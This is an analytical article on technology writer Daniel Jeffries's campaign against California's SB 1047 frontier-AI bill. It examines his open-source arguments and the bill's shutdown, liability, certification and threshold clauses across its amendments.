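# Daniel Jeffries's campaign against California's SB 1047 AI bill

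## Jeffries, the bill and his earlier defence of open source

Daniel Jeffries is a technology writer and the founder of Kentauros AI, a startup that works on AI agents. In 2024 he opposed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. He argued against it in a long post on X in May and in a press interview in July, and he signed an open letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Jeffries had worked out much of his position before the bill existed, in a November 2023 essay on open source AI. In it he drew heavily on his years in the open source software business, where companies build on code that anyone may read, change and pass on.

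Jeffries writes in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again* that he began working with the open source operating system Linux in 1998. He later joined Red Hat, one of the first companies to build a business on Linux, when it had 1,400 employees. He then became chief technology evangelist at Pachyderm, which made a data science platform, while also serving as managing director of the AI Infrastructure Alliance. Machine Learning Engineered's *The Future of ML and AI Infrastructure and Ethics with Dan Jeffries* credits him with founding the alliance.

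Sources disagree on the title he held next, at Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. TWIML AI's *Daniel Jeffries* lists him as its former "Chief Intelligence Officer". Börsen-Zeitung's *Stability AI faces a manager exodus* lists him as former Chief Information Officer, among several executives who left shortly after joining. The most likely explanation is the shared abbreviation, since TWIML AI's *Dan Jeffries*, a profile from his time at the company, uses both "Chief Intelligence Officer" and "CIO". Fortune (2024) describes him as chief executive of Kentauros AI, which it spells "Kentaurus", while the signatures of the *Open Letter* to Newsom list him as its president. He also writes the newsletter Future History on Substack.

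### Open weights and fine-tuning

By "open source AI", Jeffries mostly means models whose weights are public. The final text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or it can release an open-weight model by publishing them, which lets anyone download, run and modify the model.

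The developer of a closed model can withdraw it, fix it or block a user. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses this control over the copies, because they run on other people's machines and need no connection to the developer. It can release a safer version, but users can keep running the old one.

People who download a model can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change what it does. This takes far less data than the original training. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) cited leaked specifications, which the committee warned might not be reliable, indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). It compared this with OpenAI's own guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65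 million. The figures do not show how much fine-tuning would make a safe model dangerous, which the committee did not claim to know, but they do show why a developer cannot assume that a published model will keep behaving as it did when released.

### SB 1047 in outline

Senator Scott Wiener presented the bill as a set of basic precautions for a handful of companies. His *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* described a threshold of 10^26 computing operations and estimated that training a model of that size would cost more than $100 million. By June the cost had become part of the legal test. The final text defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model also counted if the fine-tuning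 took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. According to the committee, the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used roughly a tenth of the computing power required, so the bill was aimed at the next generation.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut down the copies under its own control, and write and publish a safety and security protocol with a testing procedure, redacted where necessary. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. The bill would have banned the release of a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological,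 radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from certain crimes that a model commits with little human supervision; and other harms of comparable gravity. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, undergo a yearly outside audit.

The bill would have been enforced by California's Attorney General, who could sue for damages and court orders. If a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could also seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. Earlier versions gave oversight to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. Legislators removed the agency in August 2024 but kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models,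 with one seat for the open source community.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California sponsored the bill, which in California means that they backed it from outside the legislature. The Action Fund's sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety, had issued a one-sentence statement in May 2023 calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Jeffries's essay is largely an attack on people who talk in those terms.

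FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* dates the bill's introduction to 7 February 2024 and its passage by the Senate to 21 May. The vote was 32 to 1. After the August amendments, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended text 30 to 9 the next day, according to Tech Policy Press. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September. In a letter quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*, he objected that it focused only on the largest and most expensive models.

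### The essay of November 2023

Jeffries's essay was in circulation by 8 November 2023, three months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, when lynx (2023), a contributor to the mailing list nettime, answered it point by point. Jeffries was writing about the European Union's AI Act, proposals to license AI developers, and what he saw as a loose alliance between companies that wanted protection from competitors and activists who expected AI to kill everyone. He thought these people meant to outlaw open source AI or bury it in procedure. SB 1047 did not expressly do either, since it had no licensing scheme and allowed the release of weights. Because the essay predated the bill, it could not address whether the bill's duties would have had a similar effect in practice.

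Jeffries begins his argument with the success of Linux. He writes that it now runs every major cloud, almost every supercomputer and most of Microsoft's own cloud business, and that open source as a whole underlies 90 percent of the world's software. He recalls that Microsoft's leaders once called Linux "communism" and "cancer", that recruiters told him all the jobs were in the proprietary system Solaris, and that veteran administrators thought only proprietary software could be secure. He hears the same sales pitch from closed AI companies today and expects it to fail in the same way.

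This is a fair reason to distrust incumbents who warn against their competitors, but it is much weaker evidence about the danger of AI models. The administrators who doubted Linux feared that it would fail the people who ran it, whereas the fear about open-weight models is that they will work well for someone who wants to do harm, and market share has no bearing on that. lynx made a related objection, that open source had won because it was economically hard to resist, which did not make it ethically better, and cited Android as an example of open code used for surveillance.

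Jeffries argues that openness makes software safer and that secrecy alone is a poor defence. He points out that experts publish the best cryptographic algorithms so that more mathematicians can look for weaknesses, and that the US government is choosing its defences against quantum computers in the same public way. He extends the argument to AI, crediting open source researchers with leading the work on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and on making models smaller.

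The extension depends on weights being like code, which a reader questioned in a comment under the essay. The reader described a model as an opaque set of weights produced from training code and training data, and said few "open source" releases include either. They compared such a release to a free compiler distributed only as a finished program, which anyone can use but nobody can rebuild from scratch. Some of the best-known models, such as Meta's Llama, did not carry an open source licence. It is unclear whether Jeffries was defending open weights or open source proper.

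At one point in his essay, Jeffries complains that his opponents want to stop companies from releasing "the weights and the datasets and the papers", which is close to full openness. But he mostly treats any downloadable model as the heir of Linux, and the likeness is only partial. A programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and correct it, but a file of weights contains billions of numbers that can't be understood just by reading them. Outsiders can still learn a great deal by probing the model, studying its internals and retraining it, and the Assembly committee accepted that closed models escape this kind of independent scrutiny. So the "many eyes" argument holds reasonably well for finding faults but is weaker for repairing them. A security patch for Linux works because the owner of the machine wants to be protected, whereas a person who plans to misuse a model will keep the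 old copy.

Jeffries also distrusts anyone who offers to keep AI safe on the public's behalf. His example is the credit agency Equifax, which by his count leaked the personal data of half the United States, yet remained part of the credit system. He argues that people leave organisations, so one that deserved trust one year may not deserve it the next, and that a corporate firewall doesn't prevent theft. These concerns are sensible, and SB 1047's drafters evidently shared the last one, since they required developers to guard their models against sophisticated attackers. But these concerns don't show that publishing weights is as safe as holding them, because anyone can already get published weights, while private ones may never leak.

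He then argues that no laboratory can foresee every problem with a technology, so developers learn what is wrong with it only when people use it. He cites OpenAI, which had feared that GPT-3 would produce political disinformation. Its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told Fortune that the most common abuse turned out to be advertising spam. After ChatGPT launched, users found exploits and posted them online, and OpenAI used what it saw to improve the model and its safeguards.

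ChatGPT, Jeffries's best example, is a closed product. OpenAI could act on the complaints because it had kept the weights and could change the model for every user at once. The example therefore supports early public release but gives little support to open weights in particular. Learning from mistakes also assumes that people can recover from them, which is hard to say of the harms that SB 1047 listed. Kohler (2024) reported in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported the bill and that his main concern about open models was irreversibility.

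The most combative part of the essay deals with extinction. Jeffries takes aim at a figure of 95 percent, which he attributes to the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, and at talk of a debate over whether the true chance is nearer 20 percent or 95. Where do these numbers come from? "Nowhere", he answers. There is no formula and no statistical model behind them, only conviction, and the people who hold it are to him a tiny faction within a tiny field. He sets against them the risks that people accept every day, such as a lifetime chance of 1 in 93 of dying in a car accident, and the good that AI could do. Driving kills 1.35 million people a year, and he imagines AI sparing a million of them. (It would have to cut deaths to about a quarter; halving them, which he also mentions, would save some 675,000.)

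Jeffries is right that nobody has measured the probability of human extinction. The figure for car accidents rests on counts of past deaths, and there are no past human extinctions to count. But the lack of a formula undermines low estimates as much as high ones. If 95 percent is a guess, so is 1 percent, and a reader who accepts this should be uncertain about the risk. Jeffries instead confidently calls fear of AI "a con job". He would need an independent reason to think the risk is small, and the essay offers mostly analogies to alien invasion, *Terminator* and Chicken Little. His own forecast of a million lives saved on the roads also has no formula behind it.

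The claim about a tiny faction has also held up poorly. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, had signed the extinction statement six months earlier, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Wiener's announcement cited a survey in which 73 percent of AI researchers expressed "substantial" or "extreme" concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. These are opinions rather than measurements of risk, the survey question was about misuse rather than extinction, and Jeffries would say that the company heads had commercial reasons to sign. Still, the worry was clearly not confined to a small group. The legal duties in SB 1047 also did not depend on any estimate of the probability of extinction, although the Assembly committee invoked that danger in recommending the bill. Developers had to consider mass casualties and damage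 far short of extinction.

Jeffries's essay is heated, but it allows for some regulation. He writes that society does not ban kitchen knives because of stabbings, or Photoshop because of faked nudes, but he accepts that self-driving cars can kill and that their makers should meet a higher standard of interpretability and risk assessment. He objected that the EU's AI Act put social media recommendation algorithms in the same "high risk" class as such cars. He wanted the law to regulate systems according to their use, whereas SB 1047 selected models by the computing power and money that went into training them, regardless of how they would be used.

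## The May 2024 post: liability, shutdown and open-weight models

On 26 May 2024, five days after the Senate passed SB 1047, Jeffries published a long post on X, his fullest known statement on the bill. He had spent several hours listening to Dan Hendrycks, the computer scientist who runs the Center for AI Safety and the Action Fund that sponsored the bill. Afterward he called the bill the "California AI Control and Centralization Bill".

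Jeffries says the bill has three aims: to let only a few companies build advanced AI, supervised by a special government agency; to destroy open source AI; and to hold model makers liable for life for any misuse or crime involving their models. He compares the threat of this liability to "the sword of Damocles".

He gives almost no textual support for the first aim. The bill had no licensing scheme, and the proposed Frontier Model Division could not block a release, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out the same month in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* But the bill applied more broadly in May than it did later. The California Legislature's text of 16 May, which Jeffries was reading, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough computing power to match the performance of a 2024 model of that size. It set no minimum training cost. Smaller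 companies would have come under the bill as hardware and training methods improved. That would have burdened them but would not have reserved advanced AI for a few firms.

His case for the other two aims rests on two definitions in the bill, both of which he quotes accurately.

### The shutdown clause

Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. In the May text, this meant stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer or storage device "within custody, control, or possession of a person". Jeffries calls this a remote kill switch and concludes it makes the bill a "de-facto ban" on advanced open source models. If the duty extended to every copy in the world, no company could have published the weights of a covered model and still complied, because a company cannot switch off a file on a stranger's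 computer.

The bill defined "a person" as any individual, company or other nongovernmental group, so the phrase could literally include everyone who had downloaded the model. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, rejected this reading when other critics put it forward. He argued that if legislators had wanted to stop every copy, they would have had no reason to mention custody, control or possession. He took the clause to cover only the developer's own copies, and he thought it treated open models too leniently because it exempted them from a safeguard he considered important.

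Mowshowitz's reading is better because the literal reading makes the words about custody almost redundant. The phrase "a person" also has an innocent explanation, since the bill imposed a shutdown duty on both developers and operators of large computing clusters, and the phrase covered both. Still, the drafters could have named the two groups, so a cautious lawyer might have worried. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) goes too far in describing the earlier versions as "unambiguously" limited to models under the developer's control.

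Even on the literal reading, the clause would not have banned every advanced open model. The duty ended once a model qualified for a "limited duty exemption", which Jeffries does not mention. A developer could claim one if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The test was demanding, but a developer that passed it could have published the weights however "a person" was interpreted.

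On 5 June, ten days after his post, the California Legislature replaced "a person" in the clause with the developer of the original model or the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models supplied under a licence granted without discretion or individual negotiation, which is how companies usually license open-weight models.

Later that month another rewrite made the clause unclear again. The version before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, stopping "a covered model" itself, or stopping all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The committee assured open source users that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch", but the definition mentioned control only for derivatives. When the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li later made the same objection as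 Jeffries, Brookings found it "more ambiguous" whether she had misrepresented the bill.

The August amendments added the qualifier "controlled by a developer" to the covered model itself. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a supporters' guide to that version, explains that a developer who has released a model's weights does not control other people's copies and has no duty to shut them down. Jeffries's reading was possible in May, though strained, but the final text ruled it out.

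### From a definition to a lawsuit

Jeffries bases his liability argument on the bill's definition of "hazardous capability". In May the bill defined this as a model's ability to enable one of the listed catastrophes in a way that would be significantly harder without a covered model. An ability counted even if it appeared only after fine-tuning or other changes by "third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities". Jeffries sums this up as "someone fine tunes a model they consider dangerous, the model maker is liable".

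The passage he quotes is mainly about testing. Under this definition, if a model refused to help with a cyberattack but an expert could remove the refusal with a little extra training, the developer could not treat the model as harmless just because it refused when first tested. The definition did not by itself make anyone liable.

To win a case, California's Attorney General would have had to show that the model was covered, that the developer had no valid exemption, and that the developer had broken a duty. A developer would have broken a duty, for example, by releasing the model without reasonable safeguards against catastrophic use of it or its derivatives, or while an unreasonable risk remained. A court would then have decided on a remedy. Jeffries doesn't mention the exemption, the need to prove a breach, or the court's role. He also exaggerates the range of harms, since "any misuse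 or crime" would include ordinary fraud, while the bill dealt only with catastrophes.

His criticism of the rules on derivative models was stronger. The May text excluded a model from that category only if someone had trained it entirely independently. A second company could have spent ten times the original budget on further training of a weak open model and still have produced a "derivative" for which the first company had duties. Mowshowitz called this the most serious problem with the bill and suggested a cutoff at 25 percent of the original computing power, or 10^26 operations if that was lower. Brookings also acknowledged the flaw. The 5 June amendment adopted a 25 percent cutoff, and the final text replaced it with fixed thresholds.

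His word "forever" also has some basis. The May text required developers to keep re-evaluating their safeguards and set no end date. The final text required an annual compliance statement for as long as a covered model remained available to the public. A company cannot recall published weights, so it might have had to file these statements indefinitely, though that is a much smaller burden than lifelong liability for other people's crimes.

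Senator Wiener described the Attorney General's role narrowly in a press release carried by the California State Senate. He said a developer would have to answer for severe harm caused by irresponsible behaviour, or for negligence that posed an imminent threat to public safety. He also disputed that the bill created broad liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. His adviser Ari Kagan called the arrangement "extremely light-touch enforcement" and pointed out that only the Attorney General could seek penalties.

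Wiener's description fits the final text better than the May version. Under the May text, the Attorney General could sue over a violation before any harm occurred. A court could order a model's deletion only in response to harm or an imminent threat, but it could impose civil penalties without either. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, objected to such early lawsuits. In August legislators restricted civil penalties for unsafe development to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Brookings describes this change as ending all lawsuits before harm or an imminent threat, but the final text still allowed the Attorney General to seek an injunction over other violations. Jeffries could have made a good argument from the May enforcement provisions, but his post does not discuss them.

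### A stranger's fine-tune

To see who would have been responsible for what, suppose that in 2026 a company spends $150 million on computing power to train a model and publishes the weights. At the mid-2024 price of roughly $100 million per 10^26 operations, given in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, this buys 1.5 × 10^26 operations. A stranger downloads the model, spends $5 million fine-tuning it for cyberattacks, and uses it to do $600 million of damage to a power grid.

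Under the May text, the company's model would be covered and the stranger's version would be a derivative. The stranger would face prosecution under other laws but would have no safety duties under SB 1047, which placed them on the original developer. The Attorney General could sue the company. If the company's experts had tried to fine-tune the model for cyberattacks before release and found nothing close to a hazardous capability, the company might have had a valid exemption. The Attorney General would then have to show that the company had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk. Without an exemption, the outcome would depend on whether the company had used reasonable safeguards and whether the remaining risk had been too high to justify release.

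If the company lost, it could face a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of its development costs excluding labour, or $15 million if computing was the only such cost. The court could also award damages to the victims, which could be far larger than the penalty given $600 million in losses.

The final text would make the case harder to win. The Attorney General would have to show that the company had failed to take reasonable care, and the court would consider how good the company's safety protocol was, whether the company had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. The model would also need to have carried out the attack or given precise instructions for it. Harm would not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The maximum penalty for a first violation would again be $15 million, in addition to damages.

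The final definition of a derivative includes copies that someone has fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, it leaves out the stranger's $5 million version unless the stranger also combined it with other software. This is almost certainly a drafting mistake, because the June version had no such condition and *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. The mistake might not have helped the company, because its duties also covered harm that the original model "materially enabled".

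Even if the stranger spends $12 million, the result is still a derivative under the May text, because any amount of fine-tuning produces one. It would also have been a derivative under the 25 percent cutoff of 5 June, because the stranger would have had to spend more than $37.5 million at the same prices to pass it.

Under the final text, the stranger's model would still be a derivative, and the company would still have duties concerning it. A fine-tune produced a new covered model only if it cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The stranger's fine-tune meets the first condition, but at the price assumed here $12 million buys only 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the price of computing fell to 40 percent of that level, the fine-tune would meet both conditions and the stranger would count as the developer of a new covered model. The company would then be in a much stronger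 position, although the text did not expressly release it from responsibility for what its own model had enabled.

Jeffries was therefore right that a developer could be held responsible for a stranger's fine-tune, which remained true in the bill's final text, but wrong that the fine-tune alone would make the developer liable.

### The chilling effect

Near the end of his post, Jeffries makes the more modest claim that the bill would "dramatically de-incentivize" the release of powerful open models. This claim does not depend on his reading of the shutdown clause, because a company that fears a lawsuit may keep its weights private even if it would probably win.

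Jeremy Howard had made this argument to the bill's authors in April, in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*. Howard runs the AI research lab Answer.AI and helped develop the fine-tuning method behind today's language models. He compared a model to a word processor or a web browser, whose maker cannot ensure that nobody will use it for harm. If the law makes the creators of such tools liable, he argued, only big companies with well-funded legal teams will be able to offer them. He also expected fear of legal trouble to discourage openness, making safety problems harder to find. In June, Answer.AI's *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) argued that the bill's impact was very different from what Wiener appeared to intend.

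The word processor comparison is weaker for the harms in SB 1047 than for everyday misuse, since a word processor does not make a biological weapon much easier to build. But Howard's point about control is sound, and fine-tuning strengthens it. Brookings reported in 2024 that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Training an open model to refuse dangerous requests will therefore not contain a dangerous ability for long. The developer would have to remove the ability or keep the weights private.

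Some of the bill's supporters accepted this. A summary of *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a conditional supporter, describes the bill as a de facto ban on open-sourcing models with hazardous capabilities, and a reasonable one if legislators set the threshold correctly. The supporters' explainer *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* similarly said that developers could open-source a covered model if tests reasonably showed that it lacked such capabilities. The bill's release rules, which Jeffries did not quote, therefore amounted to something close to a ban, but only for dangerous models.

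The harder cases are models whose danger is uncertain. In July the journalist Timothy B. Lee examined them in Understanding AI, using Meta's Llama models as his example. The largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold, but he expected that the next generation might exceed it. Meta would then have to give assurances about derivatives it could not control. Lee thought it unclear whether the company could defend a release by showing that the model prevented more cyberattacks than it enabled. Corporate lawyers tend to be cautious and might advise against publishing the weights. Lee quotes Mowshowitz's answer that if the bill stopped such a release, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped".

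That answer works if the bill deterred only releases that were too dangerous. Lee worried that it would also deter safe ones, because a company bears the legal risk of publishing a model while most of the benefits go to other people. This is plausible, but nobody could measure the effect, since the bill never became law. Developers also already faced some of the same risk, because California law holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of the bill. SB 1047 would have added explicit duties concerning derivatives and a written safety protocol that the Attorney General could use as evidence, so it would probably have made some companies more cautious. Lee also noted that the effect could be small, because the bill would not apply to powerful models if companies learned to train them for less than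 $100 million.

### The charge against Hendrycks

Much of the post is about Hendrycks personally. Jeffries called him "charming, measured, intelligent and incredibly dangerous" and accused him of lying about what the bill was for. Hendrycks had circulated an infographic presenting the bill as protecting open source AI and fine-tuned models. Jeffries was convinced Hendrycks knew this was false and was hiding a plan to centralise control of AI.

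Jeffries's main evidence of a hidden motive is that Hendrycks put the chance of AI killing everyone at 80 percent. Understanding AI reported that figure as the chance that powerful AI would pose an existential risk in the coming years. Someone who believes this has an obvious reason to want limits on open-weight models, but Hendrycks's estimate was public, so it is poor evidence that he hid his motive. It is equally consistent with his stated aim of making developers test the most powerful models before release. Jeffries cites no private statement or document that contradicts what Hendrycks said in public.

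He makes a better point when he says that the new advisory council for open source AI, listed in the infographic, would be no protection at all. The council's duties in the California Legislature's text largely support this. It would have written evaluation guidelines for open models without hazardous capabilities, suggested incentives such as tax credits for open models that the bill did not cover, and advised on future policy. None of this would have helped a company that wanted to publish a covered model. It is fair to accuse Hendrycks of overselling the council, but that does not show he meant to destroy open source AI.

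Even proof of Hendrycks's motive would not have changed what the bill required. His organisation sponsored SB 1047, but legislators voted on its wording, and a court would have started from that wording to decide whose computers the shutdown clause covered. His views were a good reason to read the bill closely, and when Jeffries did, he found two overly broad passages. Legislators began to narrow both within ten days of his post.

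## Summer 2024: the amended bill and his allies

By mid-July 2024 legislators had amended SB 1047 eight times, and Jeffries said he had read every version. On 15 July, Goldman (2024) quoted him in the Fortune article *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* as saying that despite the changes "the essence of the bill remains the same".

Jeffries objected to "a small unelected board implementing vague safety standards on a whim". He warned that "rules can change overnight", because officials could move the bill's threshold up or down, and he singled out the duty to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. He wanted legislation on "use cases" such as autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and cloning a mother's voice to cheat her child out of $5,000. His quoted remarks contain nothing about kill switches or lifelong liability.

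Whether the bill's essence had changed depends on what Jeffries meant by it. Legislators had rewritten both clauses he attacked in May and added the $100 million cost test. But the bill would still have placed duties on anyone who trained a very large model, whatever the model was for. Jeffries had favoured regulating uses since his 2023 essay, so amendments that kept this design were unlikely to win him over. Whether his more specific complaints hold up depends on the 3 July version, which was current when he spoke, and on how far Wiener's 15 August amendments answered them.

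### Certification under oath

The California Legislature's 3 July text of the bill supports his claim about perjury. It required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a certification within 30 days of a model's release and again every year. The certification had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause or enable, the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent them, and the steps the officer had taken to verify compliance.

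Bloomberg Law quoted another opponent, Chris Lengerich of Context Fund, who thought perjury made sense for statements about the past but not for predictions about a general-purpose tool. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, developed the point in a letter to Wiener. The firm acknowledged that perjury in California requires a person to act wilfully and know the facts. But it worried that officers would have to judge which dire possibilities to mention, and could be prosecuted for leaving one out. It said lawyers would then advise them to list every conceivable risk, making the certifications less informative.

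An honest but mistaken forecast is not perjury, so an officer who reported sincerely had little reason to fear prison. The padding is a more believable drawback.

The August amendments removed the oath, a month after the interview in which Jeffries had given it as his one specific example of what had stayed the same. Nathan Calvin explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Developers would send the Attorney General a "statement of compliance", which needed the same officer's signature and had much the same content. The bill would create no new criminal liability, although existing law on giving false documents to a public agency would still apply.

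### The board and the thresholds

The July text created a five-member Board of Frontier Models to supervise the Frontier Model Division. Jeffries was right that the board would have been unelected. The Governor would have appointed three members, subject to Senate confirmation, and leaders of the Assembly and Senate would have appointed the other two, which is an ordinary way to staff a regulator.

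The division could issue safety standards, charge developers fees and propose instructions for juries. Developers had to "consider" its guidance but did not have to obey it. Its main binding power was to reset the computing threshold at which the bill covered a model. "Overnight" and "on a whim" both exaggerate this power. No new threshold could apply before 2027, and the division had to take account of federal thresholds, the computing power used to train models already identified as dangerous, and the views of academics, industry and the open source community.

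When legislators abolished the division in August, they gave its most important jobs to the existing Government Operations Agency. They also expanded the board to nine members, barred members from having a financial interest in the companies they regulated, and required the board to approve the agency's regulations and guidance before they took effect. *SB 1047 is Amended*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, concluded that the division still existed "in all but name". This overlooks the powers that legislators removed, including the fees and the jury instructions. But the amendments did little to address Jeffries's complaint about an unelected board, and they replaced the division's advice on audits with binding rules.

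His complaint about movable thresholds was partly right in July. The bill had four possible tests, and officials could change only some of them from 2027:

| Test | Who could change it: 3 July text | Who could change it: final text |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval |
| Minimum training cost of $100 million | Legislature only | Legislature only |
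| Computing power used in fine-tuning | Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval |
| Minimum fine-tuning cost | No such test | $10 million; Legislature only |

The dollar amounts would have risen with inflation. Under either text, officials could not have covered a newly trained model that cost less than $100 million, however far they lowered the computing threshold. The July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, so the division could have set the threshold low enough that a small team adapting a covered model would count as a "developer" with the full set of duties. The $10 million minimum closed this gap, which was the most serious part of the objection.

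### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Jeffries had a stronger case when he called the standards vague. The July version of the bill required a developer's safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill said only that "reasonable assurance" did not mean full or practical certainty. Andreessen Horowitz objected to this definition, and six days later Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which work on open source software and AI, did the same in a joint letter.

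The July text, like the May one, allowed civil penalties before any harm had occurred, and a vague duty is more worrying if the state can enforce it that early. But Wiener had assured critics that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs", as Goldman reported.

The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which Calvin called the most common standard in existing tort law. The new wording put more weight on how the developer had behaved and less on what its protocol could guarantee. The bill's final text listed factors for judging that behaviour, such as the quality of the protocol, and called them "relevant but not conclusive".

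Some critics still found this too uncertain. *SB 1047 is Amended* pointed out that users could trick nearly all models of the time into giving instructions for a cyberattack, so much would depend on what a court considered "precise instructions". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, predicted that companies would copy one another's safety practices because that would be their safest legal defence. Supporters partly answered these concerns in *Setting the Record Straight*, their reply to critics in Congress. It noted that in July the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology had published detailed recommendations on managing the risks of such models.

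"Reasonable care" is vague, as all negligence law is, and courts make it more precise case by case. Surgeons and carmakers can consult decades of such cases, but frontier AI developers had almost none. The amendment therefore weakened Jeffries's objection but did not fully answer it.

### Regulating uses

Wiener responded to calls for rules on present-day harms by saying that other bills in the California legislature already dealt with algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and AI revenge porn. "You can't do everything in one bill," he told Fortune. This is a fair reply to anyone who thought the state was ignoring those harms, and a deepfake bill comes fairly close to Jeffries's example of voice cloning, but the reply does not address his view that the law should regulate uses *instead of* models.

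That view is strongest in his example of self-driving cars. A carmaker knows what its product is for, can test it on roads and can recall it, so a regulator has an obvious company to deal with and an obvious standard to set. None of this applies when someone uses a downloaded model to make a biological weapon. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that this is already a crime and concluded that SB 1047 would add little. But a criminal ban relies on deterrence, and an attacker may not be deterred. SB 1047 put duties on the developer, who could act before releasing the model. Whether this precaution was justified depended mainly on how much future models would help an attacker, which nobody knew in 2024.

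### Other opponents

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, came closest to Jeffries's position. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng, like Jeffries, argued for regulating applications and attacked the perjury clause, the vague requirements and the "whims of an unelected body". The wording is very similar, but Ng's letter is undated, so it is unclear whether either man borrowed from the other. Ng was more exact about the thresholds, identifying the division's power over fine-tuning as the danger to small teams. He also offered more alternatives, including a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography, standards for marking AI-generated content and more money for safety research. He had spoken to Wiener directly, but told Fortune that the later amendments did not address his concerns.

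Jeremy Howard made a different distinction in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, published in June, between releasing a model, which means handing over its weights and code, and deploying it in a working system such as ChatGPT. He argued that weights are only lists of numbers and cannot hurt anyone until someone runs them in a system. A system can have monitoring and human oversight, whereas anyone can undo a released model's training. His example was Qwen 2, a Chinese model that described Taiwan as part of China. Other developers fine-tuned it for roughly 0.03 percent of the original training time, and the new version called Taiwan a sovereign state.

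Howard therefore proposed replacing "model" with "system" throughout the bill and regulating only deployment. The bill would still have covered systems based on the computing power behind them, rather than regulating each use separately as Jeffries wanted. The change would also have removed the check on the release of dangerous weights. Howard acknowledged that others could strip the safeguards from an open source system and that the law could only make certain conduct illegal. But he accepted Wiener's stated aims and tried to make the bill achieve them, whereas Jeffries had accused Dan Hendrycks of lying about the bill's purpose.

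Andreessen Horowitz focused on startups and legal risk, and argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened trade between states. The July text does not support some of its claims about startups. The firm called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because many AI startups had raised more than that, but the threshold applied to spending on computing power for a single model, not to money raised. It also warned that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, although the bill placed the developer's duties only on those who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one on a very large scale. The firm counted three existing models above the fine-tuning threshold, but their makers had trained all three from scratch, so that threshold did not apply.

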